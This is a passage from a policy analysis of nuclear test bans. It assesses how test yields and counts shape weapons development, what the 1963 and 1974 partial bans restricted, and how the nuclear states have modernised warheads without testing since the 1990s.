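Neither group gains much from tests below a kiloton. So Kyl and Garwin, who disagreed about whether tiny hydronuclear tests help in developing new weapons, each seem to have overstated their case. The National Academy of Sciences thought that an experienced state could in principle use a series of such tests to validate a new weapon with a yield of about ten tons, though probably not one of a kiloton. The National Research Council thought that such tests might help Russia maintain or modernise its stockpile, but were unlikely to give it new strategic capabilities beyond its test experience.

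Tests above a kiloton bring much larger gains. Boosting makes weapons far lighter and more economical, but the National Academy of Sciences believed that an inexperienced state would have to test repeatedly at yields well above a kiloton to master it. The National Research Council found that newcomers could not be sure a two-stage thermonuclear weapon would work unless they held tests of several kilotons (Finding 4-13). The committee expected monitors to detect explosions of that size.

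India stopped testing, perhaps before it had a working thermonuclear weapon. It claims to have tested one, but the National Academy of Sciences reported substantial doubt about the claim. The Academy judged that India could reproduce and stockpile the fission weapon it had tested, but could make essentially no progress towards stockpiling thermonuclear weapons without further explosions.

### How many tests a new design took

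According to Garwin, a new American model took about six test explosions, and a French one reportedly took 22. Even experienced designers, then, did not rely on calculation alone, or on calculation and a single successful explosion. The full effort may have been greater, because the laboratories also tested ideas that never became weapons. Mian counts about 890 American tests related to weapon design and development.

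The United States carried out about five times as many tests as France and used far fewer per model. Experience may reduce the number of tests each new design needs, but two countries are too few to show this, and France may simply have spread its tests over fewer models.

The number of tests matters to a state that cheats, because hiding one explosion would seldom be enough. The National Research Council calculates that a state with a 90 per cent chance of hiding each test has an 81 per cent chance of hiding two and a 73 per cent chance of hiding three. On the same assumption, its chance of hiding all six tests of a typical American model would be about 53 per cent, and its chance of hiding 22 tests would be about 10 per cent.

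A state with modest aims needs fewer tests. India and Pakistan claim six each, about as many as the United States used for one model, and the National Research Council accepted that both had acquired militarily significant weapons. Garwin's numbers reflect what it took to satisfy governments that wanted highly refined warheads. At least for fission weapons, they don't refute Ford's argument that some governments might settle for less.

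### The same ban stops different states at different levels

Garwin and Ford agreed that an experienced state can change its weapons without testing if it stays close to designs it has already exploded. The National Research Council found (Finding 4-12) that Russia and China are unlikely to be able to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of designs they have tested without several multi-kiloton tests.

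Under a ban on all tests, the weapons a state can build therefore depend largely on the tests it has already done. A state that has never tested can build heavy, inefficient fission weapons. India and Pakistan can make more of the weapons they have tested, and perhaps improve them a little. Russia, which inherited the results of 715 Soviet tests, can keep and adapt a full range of thermonuclear weapons. It gives up only designs unlike any the Soviet Union tested.

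China is in between, with 45 tests. The National Academy of Sciences thought that more testing might give China warheads that were lighter or used less nuclear material, which would make it easier to put several on one missile. But the committee also thought China could use warhead types it had already tested to expand its forces considerably and put several warheads on a missile. Much of the possible weight saving would come from the non-nuclear parts of a warhead, which engineers can test as often as they like. The substitution view looks fairly strong here, because the ban would deny China some improvements without preventing a much more threatening force.

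It is harder to say what the United States and Russia lose from a test ban. According to the National Research Council, the United States explored advanced weapon technologies while it was still testing, and turning them into weapons would have taken several multi-kiloton tests. It never did so, mainly because the armed forces had no validated need for them. A ban would block these weapons now, but the United States managed without them for decades when it was free to test. The National Academy of Sciences similarly said that Russia could gain little from a new strategic warhead that performed much like those it already had.

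Neither committee said exactly where the tested design range ends. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences wrote that even Russia could not confidently develop new weapons under a complete ban, and that with normal methods it would struggle to be sure of the yield of a new 10-ton or 100-ton battlefield weapon. Ten years later the National Research Council wrote that, without testing, Russia could "almost certainly" field new low-yield battlefield weapons based on past designs. Both statements can be true if the later committee had adaptations in mind. But a government that wanted a new weapon would have good reason to call it an adaptation, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether it was one.

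These differences between states count against part of the unequal-burden view. Kyl was right that a hostile newcomer could build a crude bomb without breaking the ban, but it would then have trouble developing more advanced weapons, while the United States kept the most sophisticated arsenal in the world. The ban would not hold back a newcomer that wanted only a few crude bombs, though the National Research Council considered getting nuclear material at least as great a barrier as any limit on testing.

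### Whether better computers can replace tests

American laboratories designed much of their present arsenal on mainframe computers of the 1970s and early 1980s that performed about ten million operations a second. The National Academy of Sciences pointed out that an ordinary personal computer could perform a billion by 2000. Computing power has therefore long been only a minor obstacle for newcomers. The National Research Council thought that the technical barriers facing them were lower than ever and would keep falling as computers became cheaper and knowledge spread. This is probably one reason the later committee was so confident that a state could build a simple fission weapon without testing it.

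Computers help less with advanced weapons, because a designer needs data from real explosions to know whether a calculation is right. The American laboratories can check their software against more than a thousand tests. A newcomer that bought a powerful computer would still lack such data. The National Research Council classed states as less experienced if they lacked an adequate combination of test data, advanced instruments and sophisticated analysis. Laboratory experiments can make up for some of the missing test data. Garwin noted that lasers could already reproduce, on a very small scale, some conditions that scientists could once study only in nuclear explosions.

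The huge computers of the American stewardship programme are also a poor measure of how easily a state could invent new weapons. Garwin explains that the laboratories needed much of that computing power to judge whether ageing, flawed weapons would still work. A sound warhead is symmetrical, which simplifies the calculation, but a crack or a patch of corrosion breaks the symmetry and can make the calculation a thousand times larger.

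France has made the strongest claim for simulation, but it used simulation to extend the results of test explosions, and it chose a design with a wide margin for error. Mian reports that the French weapons establishment describes the warhead on France's air-launched missile as the first in the world shown to be safe and reliable by simulation and laboratory tests. France's new warheads follow a "robust" concept that it validated in its last series of explosions in 1995, according to the government's 2008 defence white paper, which the National Research Council quotes.

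Computers have become much more powerful in the fourteen years since the 2012 assessment, so designers can probably move somewhat further from their tested weapons than the committee supposed. The best evidence of a large change would be a warhead in service unlike anything its makers, or anyone who helped them, had exploded.

### Copying a design that another state has tested

A state can avoid much of this work if another state gives it a tested design. A. Q. Khan wrote that a Pakistani military aircraft left western China in 1982 with a bomb blueprint and enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs, according to Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* (2009). China denied it. But when Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, it handed over bomb designs that Khan's smuggling network had supplied, and investigators traced them to China.

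Warrick and Slevin (2004), in *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China*, report that the papers described an implosion weapon that was smaller and more sophisticated than the bombs of 1945 and similar to one China tested in the 1960s. Notes among the papers suggested that Chinese experts had kept advising Pakistani scientists for several years.

Pakistan and Libya made very different use of this help. Pakistan had a large programme of its own, and the design it exploded in 1998 was more modern than the one Khan's network sold to Libya. Libya had made minimal progress towards a bomb. The design it bought lacked a few key parts, and Libyan scientists told inspectors that they had not studied it seriously or known that anything was missing. American officials told The Washington Times (2008) that the blueprints were primitive and incomplete, and that the Libyans would probably have caused a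 serious accident if they had tried to use them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), as quoted in Arab News, that Libya's capabilities were "not suited for the design or manufacturing of nuclear weapons components".

The two Academies committees differed somewhat on how far a copied design can replace a test. The National Academy of Sciences expected outside help to reduce the number of tests a state needed, but thought the state would still have to explode at least one weapon to be confident that the blueprint was genuine and that its own engineers had reproduced it correctly. A substitute material or technique could cause a failure. The National Research Council was less strict. It said a state could develop more advanced weapons without testing if somebody provided a tested design,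 but it did not pursue the point because espionage and transfers between states were outside its task. Its table assumes that inexperienced states have had no such help.

This is the largest gap in the case that newcomers need tests. The committees' limits apply to a state that works from its own experience, and a newcomer with help from an ally or a spy could go further. Copying has probably become easier too. In 2008, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, the IAEA warned that much of the sensitive information from Khan's network, including some on weapon design, existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. A ban on explosions does not stop states from sharing such files. It does limit what the files can contain, since a copied design can bring a newcomer closer to what other states have already tested but not beyond it.

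## Weapons development under the partial bans of 1963 and 1974

The LTBT and the TTBT, which the superpowers accepted during the Cold War, both allowed underground tests, and both countries used these tests to keep developing weapons. A complete test ban in 1963 would have left them with little more than the designs they had already tested. The two treaties did prevent them from developing a few kinds of weapon and from learning a good deal about the effects of nuclear explosions.

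### The halt of 1958 and the surge that followed

The United States conducted 77 nuclear tests in 1958 and the Soviet Union 34, each about twice as many as the year before. This suggests that both wanted results before the testing halt that accompanied the Geneva talks.

The halt depended only on statements of intention. President Eisenhower let the formal American pledge lapse at the end of 1959, though he promised to give notice before any test. France, which had no part in the talks, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union denounced the test as a cover for Western testing. According to an extract kept by the CIA, a senator recalled in the 1963 debate that Moscow had also warned it might resume testing if France tested again.

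The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, with two days' notice. The National Academies count 30 Soviet atmospheric tests within 60 days, with a greater total yield than all previous tests. The largest yielded about 50 megatons by Russian figures, more than 3,000 times the Hiroshima bomb. President Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister that his own decision to resume "became inevitable as soon as the Soviets resumed testing" (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). The first American test followed within two weeks. It was small, underground and mainly a political gesture, but in 1962 the United States carried out some 40 atmospheric tests in the Pacific. The world total for 1962 was 178 tests, the highest for any year in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

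The Soviet Union had evidently prepared for months while the talks went on. A September 1963 letter to Kennedy, reprinted in *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty*, reminded him of his conclusion that a free society cannot keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never happen. If he was right, an open-ended halt favours whichever side can more easily order its laboratories to stay ready.

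The halt also seems to have postponed Soviet tests more than it prevented them. From 1959 to 1962 the Soviet Union averaged about 35 tests a year, almost the same as its 1958 total, while the United States averaged about 27, well below its 1958 total. NRDC's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a working paper by an American environmental group, estimates that Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962, after the halt, released 220 megatons, or 77 per cent of the energy of all Soviet tests ever held.

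Yet Kennedy told the Senate in 1963 that the tests both sides had conducted since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance. He was trying to win support for the test ban treaty, but he based his claim on a report by the responsible government agencies. On that view, the surge in testing did more harm through fallout and fear than through any military advantage.

### Testing before and after 1963

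The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) gives the official American record. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on weapons history, reproduces Russia's official count from 1996. The American figures below leave out 28 tests conducted jointly with Britain.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tests up to the end of 1962 | 300 | 221 |
| Share of these held underground | 89 tests (30 per cent) | 2 tests (1 per cent) |
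| Average per year, from the first test to 1962 | 17 | 16 |
| Tests in 1963 | 43, all underground | 0 |
| Tests from 1964 to the last | 683 (to 1992) | 494 (to 1990) |
| Share of these held underground | All | All |
| Average per year, from 1964 to the last | 24 | 18 |

The United States tested more often after the 1963 treaty than before it. From 1964 to 1970 it conducted 314 tests, more than in all the years through 1962. The Soviet average also rose, but only because the later total includes the 124 civil explosions. Without them, it fell slightly, to about 14 tests a year.

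The Soviet Union also had much more to learn about testing underground. It held no tests between late December 1962 and March 1964, partly to prepare for large-scale underground testing. By NRDC's estimates, Soviet tests released less than 0.4 megatons in 1964 and 1965 combined, compared with 134 megatons in 1962. The treaty may therefore have slowed Soviet designers for a few years. But in October 1966 they exploded a device of about 1.2 megatons underground, and in 1973 their underground tests released more than eight megatons.

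The most important American weapons of the period were developed through underground testing. The United States developed the W62 warhead for its Minuteman III missile and the W68 for its Poseidon missile after the LTBT took effect, and both warheads were in service by 1971. Minuteman III and Poseidon were the first American missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets. They let the United States threaten many more targets without building more missiles, and the LTBT did not prevent this.

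### The safeguards that the Joint Chiefs obtained

American testing stayed at a high level partly because the military had made it a condition of supporting the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August 1963, accepts the treaty's risks on the understanding that the government would adopt four safeguards:

- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground test programmes, to improve American weapons in every area of military significance;
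- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
- better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The Chiefs said their most serious reservations were about "a euphoria in the West" that would weaken its military effort, more than about any particular weapon. The safeguards were meant to prevent this. In *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, Kennedy (1963) promised that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward" and that the government would maintain strong laboratories for developing weapons. The Senate approved the treaty two weeks later by 80 votes to 19.

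When President Carter sought a complete ban in 1977, the Chiefs still cited the safeguards promised in 1963 in asking for an aggressive underground programme, according to records held by the U.S. Department of Defense. Herbert York, who became Carter's chief test ban negotiator in January 1979, thought the parties could finish in six months with enough political will. They did not, and York, quoted by Mian, explained that most of the military and practically all the permanent civilian nuclear staff opposed the treaty. Opponents argued, among other things, that only continued testing would keep experienced designers together, which was also the aim of the second safeguard.

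Carter's failure had other causes besides the safeguards. His administration gave priority to SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range weapons, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any remaining chance of agreement. But Kennedy had won support for a partial ban by promising to maintain the institutions that would most strongly oppose a complete one.

The partial ban also removed much of the public demand for a complete one, because people had feared fallout above all and the superpowers now tested underground. The National Academies found little serious effort towards a full ban over the next 14 years. The National Security Archive concludes that the LTBT "facilitated superpower nuclear arms development" by making underground tests routine. That may overstate the treaty's role, since the United States had already conducted 89 underground tests and both sides would probably have kept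 testing without it.

### What underground tests could not replace

A state cannot safely contain a very large explosion underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore expected the LTBT to preserve the Soviet lead in the largest weapons, while the Soviet Union could use underground tests to catch up with the American lead in small battlefield weapons. The Joint Chiefs accepted this because they had never thought it important to have weapons too large to test underground. The Soviet Union never deployed its 50-megaton bomb. The LTBT did stop the development of very large weapons, but neither side's forces had much use for them.

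The 1963 treaty's limits on studying the effects of explosions mattered more. In 1962 the United States' Starfish test exploded a weapon of more than a megaton about 400 kilometres above the Pacific and unexpectedly damaged satellites at great distances. In October and November of that year, during and just after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union held three high-altitude tests of 300 kilotons each, which NRDC thinks probably served its work on missile defence. Neither country could legally repeat such experiments after 1963.

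A government planning to shoot down missiles needed to know whether its radars and communications would keep working while nuclear weapons exploded overhead. The Chiefs thought both sides could build a defence without this knowledge, but a less satisfactory one. Twenty years later, according to the National Academies, opponents of a complete ban still worried that such a system might fail in use because of effects nobody had been able to measure. Supporters of a ban welcomed this uncertainty because they thought missile defences would drive the arms race, and that governments would find it hard to justify paying for a defence they could not trust.

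The treaty also prevented full trials of complete weapon systems, such as firing a missile with a live warhead, and most direct tests of how well missile silos would survive a nearby explosion. By the 1980s it hindered the X-ray laser and other proposed weapons that would eventually have needed a nuclear test in space. Both sides of the American debate agreed that the LTBT restricted missile defence and weapons in space. These restrictions were probably its largest effect on weapons development.

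### China and France outside the treaty

China and France both built thermonuclear weapons after the 1963 treaty took effect. China exploded its first in June 1967, only 32 months after its first bomb. It had conducted seven nuclear tests in total by the end of that year, while the United States had conducted 32 by the end of 1952, the year of its first thermonuclear explosion. France exploded its first thermonuclear device in August 1968, eight and a half years after its first test, and had conducted 31 tests by the end of that year, according to the Arms Control Association's annual figures.

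France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. When American officials protested about a Chinese test in 1976, a Chinese diplomat replied that the United States "had no credentials" to complain, given its own record. The exchange appears in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

If China had signed, the treaty would probably have delayed its thermonuclear weapon, since a newcomer would have found a large explosion much harder to arrange underground. The treaty is less likely to have prevented the weapon altogether. In 1964, an American intelligence committee found that neither cost, geology nor the difficulty of taking measurements would stop a new nuclear state from testing underground. India, which had joined the LTBT, did this in 1974, when it exploded its first nuclear device underground without breaking the treaty.

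Tests by countries outside the treaty gave its members some of the knowledge that they could not gain themselves under its terms. The Pentagon ran a secret programme, called Nice Dog, to monitor French explosions in the Pacific, partly to learn about weapons effects. State Department officials objected in 1972 that this amounted to taking part in the tests, which the LTBT forbade. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, overruled them.

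The three original parties never went back to testing in the atmosphere, even though France and China stayed outside the 1963 ban. French tests had helped to undermine the halt of 1958 to 1961, when the Soviet Union had stopped all testing and could point to a Western ally that had not. After 1963 the superpowers could answer any French or Chinese advance with underground tests. The partial ban could survive without France and China because it restricted its members so little, but for the same reason it did little to limit either side's weapons.

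### What the 150-kiloton ceiling stopped

The TTBT gave Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev an agreement to sign at their planned summit in mid-1974, since SALT II would not be ready in time. Nixon, weakened by the Watergate scandal, also wanted to show that he still had a foreign policy. A resolution before the U.S. Senate had called for a complete ban, but the American military and the weapons laboratories opposed one. The National Academies explain that a limit on explosive yield could produce a quick agreement if it was high enough to avoid arguments over verification and allow plenty of testing.

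The two governments signed the treaty in July 1974, but its 150-kiloton limit applied only from 31 March 1976. The Soviet Union exploded eight devices at once in an Arctic tunnel in August 1975 and five more in October. The official Russian list puts four devices in each group at 150 kilotons or more. The United States held a series of high-yield tests in March 1976. As in 1958, states that knew a limit was coming tested what they could before it took effect.

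Once in force, the ceiling sharply reduced the size of explosions. By NRDC's estimates, the total energy released by Soviet tests fell from 4.4 megatons in 1975 to about half a megaton in 1976. The number of Soviet tests rose from 19 to 21 over the same period and averaged 25 a year from 1977 to 1984, more than in the early 1970s. American tests became gradually less frequent, with no sudden drop in 1976.

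Designers could work under the ceiling because they could learn much of what they needed to know without a full-sized explosion. In a thermonuclear weapon, the fission stage that sets off the rest releases only a small part of the total energy, so a state could test that stage separately. NRDC notes that 453 of the 715 Soviet tests were below 20 kilotons, a share similar to those of the United States and France, and infers that many of them tested only this first stage. A state could also test a whole weapon at reduced yield. The Soviet Union had done this in 1961, when it tested at 50 megatons a bomb whose full yield American analysts put at 100 megatons.

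The United States therefore continued to field warheads it could no longer test at full power. The W87 and W88, which entered service on land-based and submarine-based missiles between 1986 and 1990, have publicly estimated yields of about 300 and 475 kilotons. These two warheads show that the TTBT limited only the power of tests, although Scheinman describes it as "imposing a limit on the power of new nuclear weapons". American designers could also rely on decades of earlier tests at higher yields, and a country without such a record would have found the limit a greater obstacle.

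The 150-kiloton limit did cause some inconvenience. The laboratories wanted to test as close to it as they could, which suggests that smaller tests were less useful. The limit also ruled out very large underground explosions for studying the strength of missile silos. Even so, supporters of a complete ban had good reason to complain that the ceiling was "so high as to be meaningless". Other critics called it a needless restriction. Both groups believed the treaty would do little to slow the arms race.

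### The case for a much lower ceiling

Eisenhower had proposed a ceiling on underground tests in 1960, long before the TTBT. He wanted to ban tests that produced a seismic signal above magnitude 4.75, which experts then took to mean roughly 20 kilotons, less than a seventh of the 1974 ceiling. He chose the figure because the planned monitoring system could verify it, and joint research was supposed to bring it down. The two sides were close to agreement when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960 and the talks stalled. Kennedy revived the proposal the next year without success.

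In the 1980s Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, and other arms control specialists proposed lowering the limit on test yields to about one kiloton. Their argument depended on how quickly the value of testing increases with yield. A later table from the National Research Council supports their argument, since it shows the large gains from testing beginning above one kiloton.

Opponents of test bans supplied much the same evidence, though they were trying to show how much a state could achieve by cheating. In arguments that the National Academies collected in 1985, they said that tests below one kiloton would still allow important work on battlefield weapons, weapons effects and basic design physics. Tests of 10 to 20 kilotons would allow some useful checks on the reliability of existing weapons. Tests of 25 to 100 kilotons would allow major advances in certain types of weapon, and reliability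 checks on any weapon, whatever its full yield. If they were right, the legal limit of 150 kilotons let the superpowers continue almost all weapons development, while a limit of one kiloton would have ended most of their work on new strategic warheads.

A ceiling on yield is a proxy limit, which restricts something measurable in place of the actual concern, in this case weapon sophistication. Yield tracks sophistication only loosely, but a ceiling can still work if designers cannot develop the weapons of concern without tests that exceed it. A one-kiloton ceiling would have met this condition for most thermonuclear weapons, but a 150-kiloton ceiling did not.

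A low ceiling also had a practical advantage over a complete ban. Laboratories could already produce nuclear explosions equivalent to a few pounds of explosive, and Carter's negotiators never settled whether a complete ban would cover them. A limit near a kiloton would have avoided that question and been closer to what instruments could verify, though American experts disagreed about how small an explosion they could reliably identify. Some advocates of a complete ban disliked any ceiling because it would formally permit every test below it and might be hard to remove later.

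### How much restraint the partial bans achieved

Kennedy gave the best defence of the LTBT when he argued that it should be compared with unlimited testing by both sides. A complete ban was not available in 1963. The treaty ended US and Soviet explosions in the air and in space, kept both countries from developing ever larger bombs, and left missile defence with problems that nobody could fully investigate. These were real limits on weapon quality, although they were peripheral to the arms race, and its main work of building smaller, more efficient warheads for missiles continued.

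The TTBT's defenders could cite fewer achievements. They hoped that governments would lower the ceiling in steps to zero as confidence grew, but it was still 150 kilotons when the superpowers stopped testing, and the CTBT came from separate negotiations that began in 1994. The related treaty on peaceful explosions did establish that observers could take measurements on the other side's territory, which was useful experience for verifying later agreements. But the TTBT did very little to limit how advanced weapons could become, mainly because of its ceiling.

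## What nuclear states have built since the major powers stopped testing

The partial bans still allowed underground tests, so the years since the 1990s are the first long trial of what happens when testing stops. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Britain, which had been using the American test site, stopped when the United States did. All five have since improved their nuclear forces a great deal, but public sources describe no new warhead that clearly departs from designs already tested by the country that built it or by an ally.

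### New missiles

Much of the improvement has been in missiles, submarines and aircraft, which no test ban restricts. Most of the nine nuclear-armed states deployed new nuclear-capable systems in 2025, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. China has refitted its submarines with longer-range missiles. India has recently fielded a missile that can carry several warheads to separate targets, and Pakistan is developing one.

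The constraint view concerns only warheads, so new missiles don't count against it. They do support Ford's suggestion that a ban could push competition towards things that need no nuclear test. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports, for example, that the share of modern weapons in Russia's main nuclear forces fell from 95 to 92 per cent in 2025, and that this did not seem to worry President Putin much. He was far more interested in novel systems such as the Oreshnik medium-range missile, the Poseidon underwater vehicle and the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia says flew 14,000 kilometres in October 2025.

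Missile programmes also suggest what warhead designers lose when they cannot test. Russia planned to introduce its Sarmat heavy missile in 2018. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports a successful flight in April 2022 and no other known success until May 2026. In between, one failed launch badly damaged the test silo. Russian engineers had decades of experience with such missiles and could test them as often as they liked. Under a test ban, the designers of a new warhead might never discover faults this serious.

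### What laboratories may still do

According to the National Research Council, the official American list of weapons research that the CTBT permits includes computer modelling, experiments with pulsed reactors and high-power electrical machines, laser fusion, and research on explosives and nuclear materials. It also includes subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States ran 28 of these between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Russia has reportedly run some since 1998.

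The United States uses these methods in its stockpile stewardship programme. Engineers extend the lives of old warheads by replacing or altering parts, and they choose changes that can be checked without a nuclear test. The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command report on the arsenal's reliability every year. Pifer (2024), in *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, says that each review has found no technical reason to resume testing. Laboratory officials also told Pifer, a former American diplomat, that the programme's equipment had clarified some aspects of nuclear explosions that the tests had not.

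Garwin described a simpler alternative to stewardship called custodianship, in which a state replaces critical weapon parts on a fixed schedule whether or not they show signs of age. Custodianship might cost less, and it needs less new science. The United States chose the more ambitious stewardship programme partly to keep its designers' skills. Garwin noted that much of the programme was meant to preserve the ability to design, test and certify new weapons if the ban collapsed.

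This choice has kept a large design establishment running. The government asked Congress for $9.2 billion for nuclear weapons activities in fiscal 2017 and $27.4 billion for fiscal 2027. The later figure, from Liang (2026), *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, includes $4.9 billion to restore the capacity to make plutonium cores. Remaking old parts has turned out to be a manufacturing problem as well as a scientific one. The government did not announce until November 2026 that it could again make one specialised weapons material, for the first time in 20 years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Learn more about Nuclear Stockpile*.

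### American warheads

For most of the period since 1992, the United States has turned down new warheads, even the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which needed no test. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, argued in 2007 that this warhead would make a return to testing less likely, but Congress cut its funding. The military also considered a weapon for destroying deep underground targets, but critics pointed out that it could produce heavy fallout and that an enemy could dig deeper. The test moratorium can't explain the decision against the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and there were good reasons to reject the underground weapon even without a moratorium.

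Since then the government has become much more active. Its fiscal 2026 budget request covered "seven simultaneous warhead modernization programs", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Energy Department to Reshuffle Warhead Budgets*. The association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describe some of the individual warheads, and the main recent ones are all based on older designs.

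| Warhead | Delivery | Starting point | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| W76-2 | Submarine-launched missile | Existing W76, with a much lower yield | Supplied to the Navy in fiscal 2020 |
| B61-12 | Aircraft | Existing B61 bomb, with a longer life | Production finished in 2024 |
| B61-13 | Aircraft | High-yield variant of the B61 | First unit finished in 2025 |
| W80-4 | Air-launched cruise missile | Existing W80, with a longer life | First unit due in fiscal 2027 |
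| W80-5 | Sea-launched cruise missile | Variant of the W80-4 | In development |
| W87-1 | Land-based missile | New variant of the W87 | In development, at about $16 billion |
| W93 | Submarine-launched missile | Designs and parts from past tests | Engineering development due in fiscal 2027 |

This list fits Garwin's prediction well. The W93 is the only weapon on it with a new number, and Pifer reports that it will not need a nuclear test because its designs and parts come from weapons the United States has already exploded.

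This record also fits the substitution view. The W76-2 gave the Navy its first low-yield weapon for Trident missiles. The laboratories made it by disabling the second stage of an existing thermonuclear warhead. The B61-13 is for use against "certain harder and large-area military targets". In both cases the military got a new option from an old design. If governments can usually meet new needs this way, a test ban restricts engineers more than military planners.

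The next American programmes may be a harder test of Garwin's view. Liang finds hints of three novel designs in the 2027 budget: an air-delivered weapon (probably for attacking bunkers), a warhead for a future re-entry vehicle, and another warhead for submarines. A separate programme to design and prototype weapons faster would get $499 million, up from $305 million. None of this shows how far the new designs would depart from tested ones. But the United States is now paying for the kind of work it mostly avoided for thirty years, and it still plans to certify the results without nuclear explosions.

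### British and French warheads

Britain has published the clearest official estimate of how long a new warhead takes without tests. Mian quotes a 2013 review of alternatives to Britain's Trident missile submarines, in which the government expected to need 17 years to design, certify and produce a new warhead for a ballistic missile, and about 24 years for a cruise missile warhead. These estimates assumed a "relatively well-understood concept" and American help with the non-nuclear parts. The government thought it could go faster, but only if it accepted high risk and made the work a national priority.

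This is far longer than the three years McNamara had in mind in 1963. The lack of testing explains only some of the difference, because the British figure includes production and Britain has a much smaller weapons industry. The review did say, though, that without live tests the work would rely heavily on computer models and non-nuclear trials. Britain is now developing a replacement warhead, the Astraea, in parallel with the American W93. Because Britain can draw on American work, its progress won't show what a state with 45 tests could do alone.

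France has gone further than Britain or the United States in fielding warheads that it describes as new. Its air-launched missile carries a "robust" warhead, and another new warhead was due to enter service on its submarines in 2016. In 2025 France introduced a submarine missile with an updated warhead, and it is developing another for its next air-launched missile.

Garwin had advised nuclear states to keep remaking exactly the warheads they had. But France said in its 2008 white paper, which the National Research Council quotes, that it could not guarantee identical replacements without testing. The halt in testing therefore led France to replace its old warheads with new designs.

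The French case is good evidence that a state can field a new warhead after it stops testing. But France knew a ban was coming and used its last explosions to test the idea it would rely on afterwards, much as the superpowers had hurried to test large weapons before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. A state that had not prepared would have found it harder to field a new warhead.

### Russian claims of new types

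Russian officials say openly that they are developing new types of warhead. Rady Ilkaev, scientific director of one of Russia's two weapon design laboratories, listed among its main tasks "the creation of new types of nuclear warheads required for new nuclear weapons capabilities". He also mentioned using better computers and electronics to make warheads more effective. In 2009 a US congressional commission referred to new Russian warhead designs.

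Much depends on what Ilkaev meant by a new type. Russia's Yars missile reportedly comes in one version with light warheads and another with more powerful ones for hardened targets. Either warhead could be new to Russia's arsenal and still be close to one of the many designs the Soviet Union tested. Russia does not publish enough for outsiders to tell. New models alone therefore do not contradict the constraint view.

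Russia may also be planning a new use for an old kind of weapon. In 2024 American officials said they were worried about Russian work on placing a nuclear weapon in orbit to attack satellites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids putting nuclear weapons in orbit, but a test ban does little to prevent this kind of threat, because it would not necessarily require an advanced warhead. The American Starfish test damaged satellites in 1962 with a weapon of that period.

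Bailey and Scheber predicted that Russia would move ahead while the United States stood still. Russia did modernise faster, at least until recently. But nobody has shown publicly that Russian warheads have moved further from tested designs than American ones. Russia's greatest efforts and most obvious failures have been in missiles. The large increase in short-range nuclear weapons that American commanders predicted around 2020 has not happened.

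### China's build-up from 45 tests

China has expanded its arsenal faster than any other nuclear state, though it has conducted less than a twentieth as many tests as the United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. China has also built 320 silos for long-range missiles in three new fields, though it is unclear how many hold missiles.

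The warheads seem to come from designs that China tested before it stopped testing. Its tests in the 1990s helped develop the warhead on its long-range DF-31 missiles. China may also have put several of these warheads on its older DF-5 missile, which had carried a single, much larger one. Kristensen and colleagues think two newer missiles could carry the same warhead or an even smaller existing type.

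These small warheads may be nearly as good as American ones. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, Hui Zhang's recent technical history rates the DF-31's warhead as 80 per cent as efficient as the American W88, and the smaller type as 90 per cent as efficient as the W76. If these figures are roughly right, China had almost caught up in warhead design by the time it stopped testing. Pifer argues that a ban could be a "severe obstacle" to making Chinese warheads smaller, but it would then come too late, because China had already done most of the work of shrinking them.

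China may now want weapons with lower yields. The Pentagon's 2025 report was the first to give a figure for those yields, "below 10 kilotons", and the Federation of American Scientists infers from Zhang's history that China can probably already make such warheads. China could also disable the second stage of an existing warhead, as the United States did. Kristensen and colleagues judge that a significantly different design would probably require new explosive tests, but that China could avoid them by building simpler weapons around a nuclear package it has already tested. American officials accuse China of conducting a small secret test in 2020, which China denies.

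The size of China's arsenal depends more on its supply of nuclear material than on testing. In 2023 it had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium, which might be enough for around 1,000 warheads by 2030. It would have to produce more to add another thousand by 2035. This supports Mian's argument that limits on nuclear material would restrain states more than a test ban does. China's adversaries face a far larger force than they did in 2020, although its warheads are probably no more sophisticated than those of 1996.

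### India, Pakistan and North Korea

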